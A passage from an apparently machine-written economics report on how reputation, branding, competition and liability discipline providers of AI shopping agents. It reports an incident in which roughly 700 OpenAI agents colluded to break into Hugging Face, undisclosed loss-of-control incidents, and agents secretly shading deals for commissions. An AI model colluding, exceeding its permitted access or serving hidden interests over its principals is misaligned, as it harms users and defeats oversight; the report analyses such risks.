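| 0.5 | 25% | 12 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 35 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 153 | 77 |

At r = 0.3, the company's other products reveal very little, but so do nearly two years of the household's own records. A new customer has no records, so it makes sense to give the chatbot some weight. However, using the chatbot for another five years cannot remove more than 9 percent of the uncertainty, whereas more price comparisons keep reducing it.

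### Shared models and separate instructions

Measuring r for AI companies would be difficult because there are so few of them. If an auditor tested ten providers and found a correlation of 0.3, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8. For now, any argument that r is high or low has to be based on how companies build their products.

A shared base model is the main reason to expect a high correlation. If a model tends to invent facts or misreport its own work, the fault is likely to appear in both the chatbot and the agent, so a user who catches it in one has learned something about the other. The same managers also set standards across products. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept the model's faults out of everything it might have built on it. Ability and faithfulness were also correlated in Liu's negotiation benchmark, but both were measured in the same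 negotiations, so the result is weaker evidence of how well a coding test would predict loyalty.

The best evidence for a low correlation is that one model can behave very differently under different instructions. In the credence goods game, GPT-5.1's honesty as a seller depended mainly on the goal in its prompt. A company could build an excellent tutor and a disloyal shopping agent on the same model. Products also differ in their tools and software. Claude Code became worse in spring 2026, while developers who used the same models directly noticed nothing.

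The products also make money in different ways. A coding tool earns no commission on purchases, so years of good service from it don't show how the company behaves when a seller offers a commission. Pan and colleagues' bargaining games showed that good results don't guarantee honesty even within a single task.

These arguments mostly concern different qualities. Competence depends heavily on the base model, so a good chatbot is probably a fair sign that the company's agent can bargain. Loyalty depends more on instructions and revenue, and r is probably much lower for loyalty. The best evidence of loyalty would come from a product that exposes the company to a similar temptation. A search tool or chatbot that carries advertising is therefore better evidence than a coding tool, though it shows only how the company treats ads that users can see.

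### When one failure costs every product

A low correlation would matter less if the company feared that cheating on one product would hurt sales of its others. *Pooling reputations* (Andersson, 2002) shows how this can work by extending Klein and Leffler's argument to a company with two products. If customers who catch the company cheating on one product stop trusting both, profits from the first can deter it from cheating on the second, even when the second would not earn enough to do so alone. The company does better by staying honest if the future profit from both products exceeds the gain from cheating on both.

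A company can use one product to guarantee the quality of another only if the first earns more profit than is needed to keep the company from cheating on it. Rasmusen explains that competition removes this extra profit by pushing each product's price down to the level that is just enough to prevent cheating. A company with market power has extra profit that it can stake on the quality of its other products, losing it only if it cheats.

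Selling more products under one name does not automatically make a company more honest. A provider that cheats on every product multiplies both its gain and its possible loss, as it would with more customers. If customers always noticed cheating, these effects would cancel out, and Cabral (2007) proves in *Optimal Brand Umbrella Size* that a shared name would then change nothing.

The shared name helps when customers notice only some of the cheating, because two products give them two chances to notice. Hakenes and Peitz (2004), in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, derive the condition from a model in which a company chooses the quality of two products once and sells each of them twice. Customers may discover poor quality between the two sales. In the notation used earlier, with V now standing for each product's future business ($99 in the earlier example), separate names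 require g ≤ p × V. A shared name requires

g ≤ p × (2 − p) × V

where p × (2 − p) is the chance of noticing the cheating in at least one of the two products. At p = 3 percent, that chance is 5.9 percent, and the largest gain the provider would refuse rises from $2.97 to $5.85. The provider that would have shaded for $5 now stays honest. With ten such products, it would refuse gains of up to $26.

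With two products, the shared name changes the outcome only if p is between about 2.6 and 5.1 percent. Above that range, the provider would be honest even under separate names, and below it, the provider cheats even under a shared one. Customers must also expect good quality to begin with, because if they expect both products to be poor, the provider has no reason to spend money on better ones.

The calculation changes when one product is a chatbot whose faults customers always see, because the provider would then shade only the agent's deals. Suppose a customer who catches the agent shading a deal also drops the chatbot. At p = 3 percent, the chatbot's future profit from that customer must be at least $68 to deter a $5 gain, the same sum a warrant on each deal would have to put at stake. A margin of about $14 a year on the chatbot would be enough.

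The chatbot increases the penalty, but it doesn't help anyone notice a shaded deal. If p fell to 0.3 percent, the chatbot's future profit would have to be nearly $1,570 per customer. For repairs, where p is zero, no penalty is large enough. Hakenes and Peitz find more generally that a shared name cannot guarantee quality when customers easily discover faults in one product but rarely in the other, because the company would cheat on the second.

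Honest companies also have failures, and a shared name can make those more damaging. In Cabral's example, a product works 90 percent of the time if the company makes an effort and 60 percent if it doesn't. If customers abandon a name after any failure, an honest company that gives each product its own name has a 10 percent chance per period of losing each product's reputation, and a cheating company has a 40 percent chance. When two products share a name, the chances of losing it are 19 and 64 percent. The gap widens from 30 to 45 points, which makes cheating less attractive, but the honest company loses its whole business nearly twice as often.

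If the company cares enough about the future, customers can be more forgiving and leave only when both products fail at once. An honest company would then lose its name in 1 percent of periods. Cabral finds that this lenient rule is best for very patient companies, that separate names can be best for moderately patient ones, and that the strict rule helps only where trust would otherwise be impossible.

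### What shoppers do when products share a name

All these incentives depend on whether customers link a company's products. Tülin Erdem's 1998 study of toothpaste and toothbrush purchases found that experience with a brand in one category changed what buyers expected of it in the other, though Cabral describes the effects as small. *An Empirical Investigation of the Spillover Effects of Advertising and Sales Promotions* (Erdem and Sun, 2002) used supermarket scanner data on the same two categories. It found that a brand's advertising, prices, coupons and displays in one category affected its sales in the other, but found no such effects between different brands.

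A shared name can also increase trust when nothing else changes. Keller, Geyskens and Dekimpe, in *Opening the Umbrella*, studied two Dutch supermarket chains that replaced more than 50 names on their cheapest own-brand goods with a single one, without changing the products or suppliers. They compared sales in 53 categories at one chain and 47 at the other against sales at seven chains that kept the old names. The goods became more attractive at any given price, and sales became less sensitive to price. The same happened at a Belgian chain. Some of the gain may have come from recognition rather than beliefs about quality. Still, an AI company could expect a similar benefit from putting a famous name on its agent, whether or not the agent was good.

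Bad news about one product can also hurt sales of others under the same brand. Cabral cites a study that found the 1986 reports of sudden acceleration in the Audi 5000 reduced demand for the Audi Quattro too. Rasmusen cites scanner data on a grocery company whose existing customers bought less of the original brand after its new product failed.

But when a product fails, customers often avoid only similar products. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) studied toy sales after American regulators issued 212 recalls of children's products in 2007, in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*. Manufacturers with recalls lost sales of the types of toys involved, relative to their other toys, but the researchers found no spillover to the same companies' dissimilar toys. Rival manufacturers without recalls also lost sales, so shoppers may have blamed the type of toy more than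 the company.

The punishment can also be brief. Mackalski and Belisle, in *Measuring the short-term spillover impact of a product recall on a brand*, compared sales before and after a 2003 recall of Land O'Lakes butter. The harm spread to the brand's related products but soon faded.

These were physical goods, most of which shoppers could judge for themselves, and recalls are announced publicly, unlike shaded deals. If customers treat a chatbot and a shopping agent as they treated dissimilar toys, the risk of losing chatbot customers will do little to deter the developer from shading the agent's deals. If only one in four customers who caught the agent shading also dropped the chatbot, the margin needed on the chatbot to deter shading would rise from $14 to about $55 a year. If all of them dropped it but came back after a year, the margin needed would be about $75.

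## Few providers and shared reputations

A customer who catches an agent shading and drops the whole company still needs an assistant, and a handful of companies supply most of them. By June 2026, ChatGPT's share of the assistant market had fallen below half for the first time, although it still had more than a billion monthly users (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). The research firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4 percent and 1.1 billion users, Google's Gemini at 27.7 percent and 662 million, and Anthropic's Claude at 10.3 percent and 245 million (Monavista, 2026, *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude*). No other assistant had 5 percent or more.

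Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' market shares. Those three shares alone give 46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 3,026, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The market looks even more concentrated when measured by visits instead of users. The firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of the 76 billion sessions on six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

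Sensor Tower's market-share and user figures imply a total of about 2.4 billion users, so they probably count many people once for each assistant they use. This overlap matters for reputation because someone who already has a second assistant on their phone can easily leave the first.

Businesses buy differently, but their choice is narrow too. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80 percent of it from companies that pay according to use (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

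### Many brands on three model families

The market for agents looks more crowded than the market for models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, from chat assistants to office software. Nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Apart from Chinese developers, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran their own models. Nine of the 30 agents let users choose between different companies' models. Others picked a model automatically, such as HubSpot's Breeze, a set of agents for businesses that used only OpenAI's models.

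A household that switches brands may therefore get the same model again. Suppose that 30 brands are spread evenly over three model families, that each family is equally likely to be good or poor at bargaining, and that the model alone decides how well an agent bargains. A household that leaves a poor agent and picks another brand at random has about a one-in-three chance of getting the same family. The chance that the new agent is also poor is then about 67 percent (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), compared with 50 percent if every brand had its own model. A household that knew which model each agent used could choose a different family and bring the figure back to 50 percent, but Stocker and Lehr point out that users may not know which other companies' products they depend on.

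Switching to a different model family helps less than it seems, because models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

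On the first leaderboard, accuracy affected the agreement rate much more than a shared developer did, which added only about 2 percentage points. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the study's statistical model predicts agreement of about 74 percent. So the more accurate the agents a household is choosing between, the more alike their errors are likely to be.

The same paper simulated a job market in which firms used AI models to rank real résumés and each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have been rejected by all of them. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20 percent were rejected by all of them. Similarly, one agent after another could pass over the flat a household would have liked best.

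These tests don't involve bargaining, and the models are older than those in today's agents. They also bear more on competence than on loyalty.

Shared models make quality easier to check. Staufer and colleagues note that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. Households could also learn from users of other brands on the same model, at least about how well it bargains. But a fault in a popular model affects many brands at once, and a household that blames the brand punishes the wrong company. The model's developer loses some fees when the household cancels, but gets them back if the next brand uses the same model.

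### Somewhere better to go

Johannes Hörner (2002) explained why competition matters even to a firm that customers trust so much that it could otherwise relax. In his model, disappointed customers leave even a trusted firm because its rivals offer an attractive alternative. The risk of losing customers keeps good firms working hard, but good firms that have bad luck also lose their customers and leave the market.

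That problem would be severe for delegated deals. Suppose every household judges its provider by price alone and leaves whenever a comparison shows that it overpaid by more than the $44 cut-off used earlier. An honest provider would lose 43 percent of its households in a year, and one that makes every deal $5 worse for the household would lose 46 percent.

Leaving is also a weaker punishment when there are few places to go. Suppose that all providers shade, and that the household notices 3 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. Each time it notices, it moves to the next provider, and it returns to the first once it has tried all the others. On average it makes 33 purchases with each rival. A dollar of profit that the first provider will earn when the household returns from one rival is worth

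δ = p × d / (1 − (1 − p) × d) = 0.748

today. The customer's future business was worth $99, so with n providers the largest gain that the first one would refuse is

p × $99 × (1 − δⁿ⁻¹)

| Number of providers | Largest gain per deal the provider would refuse |
|---|---|
| 2 | $0.75 |
| 3 | $1.31 |
| 4 | $1.73 |
| 10 | $2.75 |
| Customer never returns | $2.97 |

A provider that could gain $2 per deal by shading would stay honest if there were ten providers but would shade if there were four. The limits in the table are based on rivals that also shade. The limit returns to $2.97 if the household's next provider is honest, because the household then has nothing to notice and stays there, or if the household gives up on agents and does its own shopping.

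However, more competition can also undermine quality. Rachel Kranton (2003) showed that firms competing for market share can undercut each other's prices until they no longer earn the premium that made quality worth protecting. In the household example, halving the $1 margin would halve the largest gain the provider would refuse, to about $1.49. The laboratory sellers who competed on price and kept undertreating their customers fit this prediction.

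The large AI companies still seem to have something to lose. Kahn reports that Anthropic earns more than two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spends on computing, though the company warned investors that it might have to cut prices. With three or four providers of this size, a dissatisfied customer can switch, and each provider has profits to protect. But customers rarely have a reason to switch, which weakens the pressure on providers.

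### The cost of leaving

Customers who do see a problem may stay because switching agents is a nuisance. An agent that has learned the household's shoe sizes, allergies and preferred airlines is more useful than a new one, and Stocker and Lehr expect memory and personalisation to become ways of locking customers in. They also expect buying agents to help consumers move between shopping platforms, but that would not make it easier to switch agents.

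Weak evidence against an agent may not justify even the small effort of switching. After one unfavourable comparison, the household should put the chance that its agent is good at 44 percent, and the chance that an unknown rival is good at 50 percent. If a good agent is worth $500 a year more than a poor one, switching gains the household about $30 a year on average. A household that would have to spend two evenings teaching a new agent its preferences could reasonably keep the old one. Shading by a few dollars a deal would rarely produce stronger evidence than one unfavourable comparison.

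Most of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but Kahn reports that the company increasingly offers lower prices to those who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend that they cannot cancel. A business that signs one can still complain, but its threat to leave has little force until the contract runs out.

### Open-weight models as a way out

Customers who distrust every large provider can instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To measure what they would give up, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index of general ability and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was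 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January at four months.

Moonshot also prices Kimi K3.1 Pro competitively, charging the same as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

An open model limits how much a closed provider can shade, at least with informed customers. If an agent built on the open model would pay $5 more per purchase because it bargains worse, a household that knew this would accept $5 of shading but not $10. Neither index measures bargaining, so nobody yet knows whether three months' lag costs a household $5 per purchase or nothing.

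Few households will run such a model themselves, so most will need a company to host it, and that company can also shade. Unlike with closed models, anyone can obtain a trusted copy of the weights, so the tests described earlier can show whether the host runs the model it advertises. Customers can also keep the same version for years and move it to another host. But the host could still instruct the model to favour certain shops.

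A developer may also lack the capacity to serve everyone who wants to switch to its model. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing power (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can host it, so a shortage at one company matters less.

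### A reputation that belongs to a group

A household whose agent cheats it may conclude that AI shopping agents in general can't be trusted. Economists use the term "collective reputation" for a reputation that a group of firms or people shares.

In Jean Tirole's 1996 theory, people see an individual's record only imperfectly, so they also judge the individual by the group's record. Someone who joins a distrusted group gets little trust however they behave. They gain less from honesty, so they are more likely to cheat, which keeps the group's reputation low. New members can suffer for their predecessors' conduct long after those predecessors have left, and a burst of corruption can have lasting effects. Jonathan Levin (2009) studied how such reputations develop over time and likewise found that a person's incentive to behave well depends on how their peers behaved in the past.

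A shared reputation weakens each firm's reason to protect it. Suppose three equally large providers each lose the same amount of business when one of them is caught taking secret commissions. The culprit bears only a third of the total loss, so it would be tempted by a third of the gain it would need if it bore the whole loss. Going by Sensor Tower's June shares, OpenAI would bear nearly half of any damage to assistants in general and Anthropic about a tenth, so the largest provider has the most reason to protect the industry's reputation.

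Sharing a name can also improve conduct. Zvika Neeman, Aniko Öry and Jungju Yu (2019) compared two firms that sell under one brand, so that customers cannot tell them apart, with two firms that use separate brands. In the long run, each firm in the shared brand is tempted to rely on the other's investment in quality. But in the short run, the shared brand reduces the temptation to exploit a good reputation, roughly because customers who can't tell the firms apart never become quite sure of either. Which effect is stronger depends on customers' initial beliefs and the kind of evidence they receive.

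The market for AI agents meets some of the conditions for a collective reputation. Customers see each provider's record very imperfectly, as Tirole assumes, and a new agent from an unknown company is likely to inherit the reputation of agents in general. But customers know the largest providers by name and can tell them apart, which they can't do with the two firms in the shared brand. Because there are only three or four of these providers, each bears a large share of any damage to their common reputation. A taxi driver in a big city bears almost none of the harm that one dishonest ride does to the reputation of the city's taxis.

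### What happens to rivals after a scandal

The clearest measurement of a shared reputation comes from the car industry. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues (2023) estimated how the scandal affected the other German carmakers, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, which the regulators had not accused. They used a model of how American buyers choose between vehicles, and checked the result by comparing German and other carmakers before and after the scandal.

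The other German makers lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $7.7 billion. They gained some buyers who avoided Volkswagen and lost others who no longer wanted diesel cars, but the largest effect came from damage to the reputation of German cars. Internet searches and the tone of social media posts also suggested a loss of reputation. In the toy recalls described in the previous section, manufacturers without recalls also lost sales.

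In both cases, shoppers seem to have judged other firms by what they had in common with the guilty one, which was the country for the cars and the type of product for the toys. If one AI provider were caught taking secret commissions, customers might reasonably suspect other providers that earn commissions. They would have much less reason to suspect a provider that earns money only from subscriptions.

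So far, the evidence from 2026 is mostly about quality that customers can see, and in those cases they do move to rivals. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed markedly to 45 percent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong rival model from OpenAI, although some people blame the season. ChatGPT held more than half of the market until January but only 46.4 percent by early summer, while Gemini and Claude gained. Monavista cites ChatGPT's many ads, which users can also see, as one source of annoyance.

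Disputes about conduct have had less visible effects. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Yet its revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times that of a year earlier. Because the dispute was about principle rather than bad service, it may have attracted some customers while putting off others.

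OpenAI's experience looks similar. ChatGPT had a record 61.35 billion sessions in September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in did not harm people through their use of ChatGPT, and many users may never have heard of it.

There are signs that the wider public judges AI providers as a group. Before Anthropic published its filing, Gizmodo reported that the filing would list public hostility to AI products and data centres as a key risk. People who object to data centres mostly don't care which company owns them, so one provider's good conduct gives it little protection. But this hostility may affect laws and building permits more than people's choice of shopping agent.

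None of these episodes shows whether a proven case of disloyalty would drive users to rivals or away from agents altogether. Researchers could use Bachmann's method to find out if they had weekly figures for each provider before and after a scandal with a known date. They would need to separate the scandal's effect from the fast growth in use. Sessions on the six chatbots rose by 37 percent in a year, or about 2.7 percent a month, so if a provider lost 2 percent of its sessions to a scandal, one month's growth could hide the loss in the monthly totals.

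## Rare large failures and clean records

So far, the bad deals in the household example have cost a few dollars each. An agent can also do well on thousands of purchases and then lose a large sum on one, for instance, by paying a fraudulent seller or signing a contract its principal cannot get out of. Such losses are often easy to notice, but they are so rare that even a careless provider can keep a clean record for a long time.

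### One failure in 10,000 deals

Suppose a careless provider's agent loses $50,000 in one deal out of 10,000, and a careful provider's agent never does. The careless agent costs its users an average of $5 per deal, as much as the shading in the earlier example. If a million households each made 20 purchases a year through it, it would cause 2,000 of these losses a year, or $100 million. The other 998,000 households would have nothing to complain about. If users rated every deal, giving one star to those with a loss and five to the rest, the failures would lower the agent's average rating by 0.0004 stars.

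If the failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n deals is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 1,000 deals at f = 1/10,000, that is about 90 percent, so a careless agent will usually pass a test of that length.

To rule out this failure rate with 95 percent confidence, the record must be so long that a careless agent would produce it at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

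because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small f, ln(1 − f) is about −f. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At one failure in 10,000, it requires about 30,000 clean deals.

The household would notice a $50,000 loss without seeing a comparison deal, so every purchase now counts as evidence. Even so, it would need 1,500 years to make 30,000 purchases. A thousand households that reported every failure to one another would need 18 months. But if the provider updates its agent every two months, they would make only about 3,300 purchases with each version, and a careless version would have a 72 percent chance of causing no failures in those purchases. The provider serves a million households, so it would have 30,000 deals in about 13 hours.

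The formula also assumes that deals are independent and that the failure rate stays constant. Thirty thousand successful orders of paper towels in a quiet week are poor evidence of how an agent will handle a new kind of fraud.

### When customers learn only from bad news

In this example, customers see either a failure or another uneventful deal, and no event proves that an agent is careful. Economists call this learning from bad news. If the household initially gives its provider a 50% chance of being careful, that probability rises to 1 / (1 + (1 − f)ⁿ) after n clean deals.

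| Clean deals | Years for one household | Chance that a careless agent would have the same record | Probability that the provider is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 99.8% | 50.05% |
| 200 | 10 | 98% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 90% | 52.5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 37% | 73% |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 5% | 95% |

After a single failure at any point, the probability that the provider is careful falls to zero, because a careful provider never fails. If careful providers failed once in 100,000 deals, a failure after 1,000 clean deals would reduce that probability from 52 to 10 percent.

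*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) studies how this kind of learning affects a firm's willingness to invest. In the model, a firm pays to keep its quality high, but quality changes only occasionally, and customers see neither the spending nor the quality. They pay more when they think good quality is more likely.

With bad news, investing in quality protects a firm against a failure that would destroy its reputation. A firm with an excellent reputation invests because it has the most to lose. Below some threshold, a firm stops investing because its remaining reputation isn't worth protecting. Customers then expect poor quality, which makes recovery harder, and a failure eventually destroys what remains. The threshold also depends on customers' expectations, so within a certain range of reputations, a firm invests only if customers expect it to.

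The incentives are reversed when customers learn from good news, such as an actor's Oscar or another rare success. A success raises any firm's reputation to the top, so firms with poor reputations gain the most from one and therefore invest. A firm at the top stops investing and relies on its reputation until customers lose faith in it. An AI agent can produce both good and bad news, such as a surprisingly large refund that a customer describes online or a payment to a fraudster. A provider with a strong reputation has more reason to prevent the payment than to pursue the refund.

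But if failures are rare enough, even a firm with a perfect reputation doesn't invest. In the bad-news version of the model, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn derive a condition for investment that one can rearrange as

c / (1 − c) < λ × μ / (r × (r + λ + μ))

c is the cost of investing as a share of what good quality is worth to customers, and μ is the number of failures a year that customers would see if quality were poor. λ is the rate at which quality can change, and r is the interest rate. The earlier assumptions about updates give λ = 1.2, and r = 0.2 roughly matches the discount factor of 0.99 per deal. Good quality is worth $100 a year to the household, the average loss it prevents.

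If the household knows only about its own purchases, μ is 20/10,000 = 0.002, and the provider will spend at most 85 cents a year on that household's safety. If 500 households tell one another about every failure, μ is 1, and the provider will spend up to $71 a year on each. Real providers would probably spend less, because providers in the model can charge customers the full value of good quality.

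Giving customers more information does not always encourage a firm to invest in quality. If customers see good news more often than bad news, a firm can soon recover from a failure. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn show that when quality also changes quickly, the firm may stop investing altogether. This could apply to a provider that follows each failure with an impressive new model.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies partners who cannot observe each other's effort directly. Caring more about the future always makes cooperation easier, but learning results sooner can make it harder for patient partners. This is because when partners judge a long period all at once, a single threat can deter cheating throughout it, and they punish honest bad luck less often. A yearly report on an agent's failures might therefore discipline a patient provider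 better than a live feed.

Their work also helps explain why bad news is so useful. If partners can react almost immediately, an hour without a success is weak evidence of cheating, and punishing it would mostly hurt honest partners. A failure that cheating makes more likely is a much better reason to act.

### Small purchases before a large one

People often test a new agent on small purchases before they trust it with a large one. This is sensible if the agent behaves the same way at every price, but a provider has more to gain from a large deal.

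In the earlier example, the household's future business was worth $99 to the provider. If the provider earns a 4 percent commission by choosing one shop over a cheaper one, the commission exceeds $99 on any purchase above $2,475, so the provider gains by cheating even if the household is certain to notice and leave. If the household notices only 3 percent of the time, the provider gains by cheating on any purchase above about $74, well below the household's typical purchase of $500.

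An operator can also plan such a betrayal from the start, using the "speed washing" described earlier. Hu and colleagues add that an agent, unlike a human swindler, shows no signs of nerves and can run as many copies at once.

An average over deals hides a rare large failure. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases of $20 at the best available price, then pays $50,000 for a house extension it could have arranged for $40,000. It did well on 99.9 percent of its deals and overpaid by only $10 per deal on average. But the overpayment was 14 percent of the $70,000 it spent, and only 29 percent of that money went on good deals.

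Weighting deals by their value, as the freelance site described earlier does with its ratings, brings the loss into view. It also shows how little evidence there is. A common measure of how many equal-sized deals a weighted record is worth is

(sum of the values)² / (sum of the squared values)

which is about 2 for this agent. Before the extension, the same formula gave 1,000, but those deals were all small. A household that is about to delegate a large purchase therefore learns most from the agent's record on other large purchases, and few agents will have made many of them.

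### What a failure costs the provider

Suppose the careless provider could prevent its failures with a check that costs 20 cents per deal. The check would save customers $5 per deal. But if only the victim of each failure leaves, the provider loses $99 once in 10,000 deals, or about 1 cent per deal, so it skips the check. The check would be worth paying for only if each failure drove away about 20 customers.

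Evidence on how markets treat people who have harmed their clients comes from Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*. They followed about 1.2 million advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They counted an adviser as having committed misconduct if, for example, a customer's complaint had ended in a settlement or a regulator had ruled against the adviser. In a typical year, 0.6 percent of advisers had a new case. Advisers lost their jobs much more often after misconduct, but most stayed in the industry, as their situation a year later shows:

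| One year later | After misconduct | Without misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| At the same firm | 52% | 81% |
| At another firm in the industry | 21% | 10% |
| Out of the industry | 27% | 9% |

Firms that hired these advisers paid less and employed more people with misconduct records. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in serving customers who don't know that the records exist or how to read them. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary investors and in counties with older or less educated populations. The records are public, so publishing failures is not enough to make customers act on them.

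As in the household example, a bad record was more informative than a clean one. Advisers with past misconduct were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, with a yearly risk of about 3 percent compared with 0.6 percent. About 7 percent of advisers had such a record, so the risk for the rest must have been about 0.4 percent, not far below the average.

These figures cover the advisers' careers, so they don't measure how many clients each case drove away. Most of the recorded punishment came from employers, who could see the misconduct and dismiss the adviser. The provider of an AI agent can withdraw a faulty version, but the provider itself has no employer to see its misconduct and punish it.

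### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately on a cybersecurity test worked together to break into Hugging Face. On September 29, about a month after METR and OpenAI published their reports, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

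That number makes a mass departure of users very unlikely. It doesn't show that the incident did OpenAI no harm, because the company might otherwise have had more users. A count of all users would also hide a loss among the much smaller group who let agents spend their money.

The incident is also a weak test of how customers react to harm. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets.

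Users may also have known about only some of OpenAI's failures. California sued the company on November 16, seven weeks after it announced its user numbers. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. They concern tests rather than customers' deals, but a similar gap in disclosure about deals would make a clean record weaker evidence of reliability. If the public heard of only one failure in three, ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 90,000 deals without a reported failure, instead of 30,000.

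California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that every major AI lab faces it (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Customers who accept that reply may see little point in moving to a rival, even if they are worried.

The state wants the court to order changes, to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would come to $400,000. Other ways of counting could lead to a far larger sum.

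### Liability and insurance

The usual answer to rare losses is to make the provider pay for them. If the careless provider had to repay every $50,000 loss, its failures would cost it $5 per deal on average, and it would pay 20 cents for a check that prevented them. Each victim would only have to recognise and prove one loss, and customers would not have to estimate the failure rate. In the laboratory markets described earlier, liability prevented failed treatments far better than reputation did, although the software enforced liability perfectly.

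Insurance can cover a provider that is too small to absorb a $50,000 loss. An insurer that covers many providers sees more deals than any household, so it can estimate failure rates better. If it charges careful providers less, customers can also learn something from the premiums that they can't learn from a clean record. If it charges everyone the same, a provider saves nothing by being careful. Households could instead buy their own insurance for a little over $100 a year each, but that would give the provider no reason to prevent losses.

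Liability is weaker when losses exceed what a firm can pay. Suppose a provider has $2 million, and one fault affects 1,000 households on the same day. The average loss is still $5 per deal, but when the fault occurs, the households lose $50 million and the provider can repay only 4 percent of it. Its expected cost is therefore 20 cents per deal, and it has no reason to spend more than that on prevention.

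A few large claims can make up most of the total. Egan and colleagues report, for example, that the median settlement among financial advisers was $40,000 and the mean was $550,000. Insurers can spread such losses if they happen at different times to different firms. This is harder with AI agents, because a fault in a widely used model could cause claims against many providers at once.

A provider could also put up a security deposit that it would lose after a failure. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make it unprofitable to abandon a bad name and start again, but they point out that this would be an effect of regulation rather than reputation. A deposit large enough to cover the $50 million loss would also shut out the provider with $2 million, however careful it was.

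None of these remedies works if nobody recognises the loss. Suppose a company's agent signs a five-year software contract for $10,000 a year more than a better agent would have agreed to. The company loses $50,000, but every invoice matches the contract, so it sees no reason to complain. If customers recognised 3 percent of such losses, repaying those would cost the provider only 15 cents per deal on average. To make the provider bear the full average loss of $5 per deal, courts would have to award about 33 times the loss, or $1.67 million, in each recognised case. An insurer would receive so few claims that it might offer this provider its lowest premium.

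## How undercover shoppers measured human intermediaries

The company with the overpriced software contract would recognise its loss if it could see what someone else had negotiated for the same contract at the same time. Real customers have no such comparison, but researchers can create one. In an audit study, they pose as ordinary customers (mystery shopping) and compare what they receive with a standard they know in advance. Economists have tested financial advisers, insurance salespeople, taxi drivers and stockbrokers this way.

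### How to create a comparison deal

The researchers first choose a case with a known right answer, such as the shortest route between two addresses. They train several shoppers of similar age and manner to present it in the same words. Then they vary one feature, for example whether the passenger seems to know the city, and rotate the versions across shoppers and times of day. Each shopper records the advice, route or price. The researchers compare those records with the right answer to measure how far the intermediary fell short, and compare the versions with each other to measure the effect of the feature.

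It helps a great deal if the shoppers act at nearly the same moment, because chance events such as a clearance sale then affect all of them. In the household example, it took 112 separate purchases by each of two agents to detect a $25 gap when prices varied by $75. If both agents buy the same item at the same moment, and ρ is the correlation between the two prices, the number of matched pairs needed is

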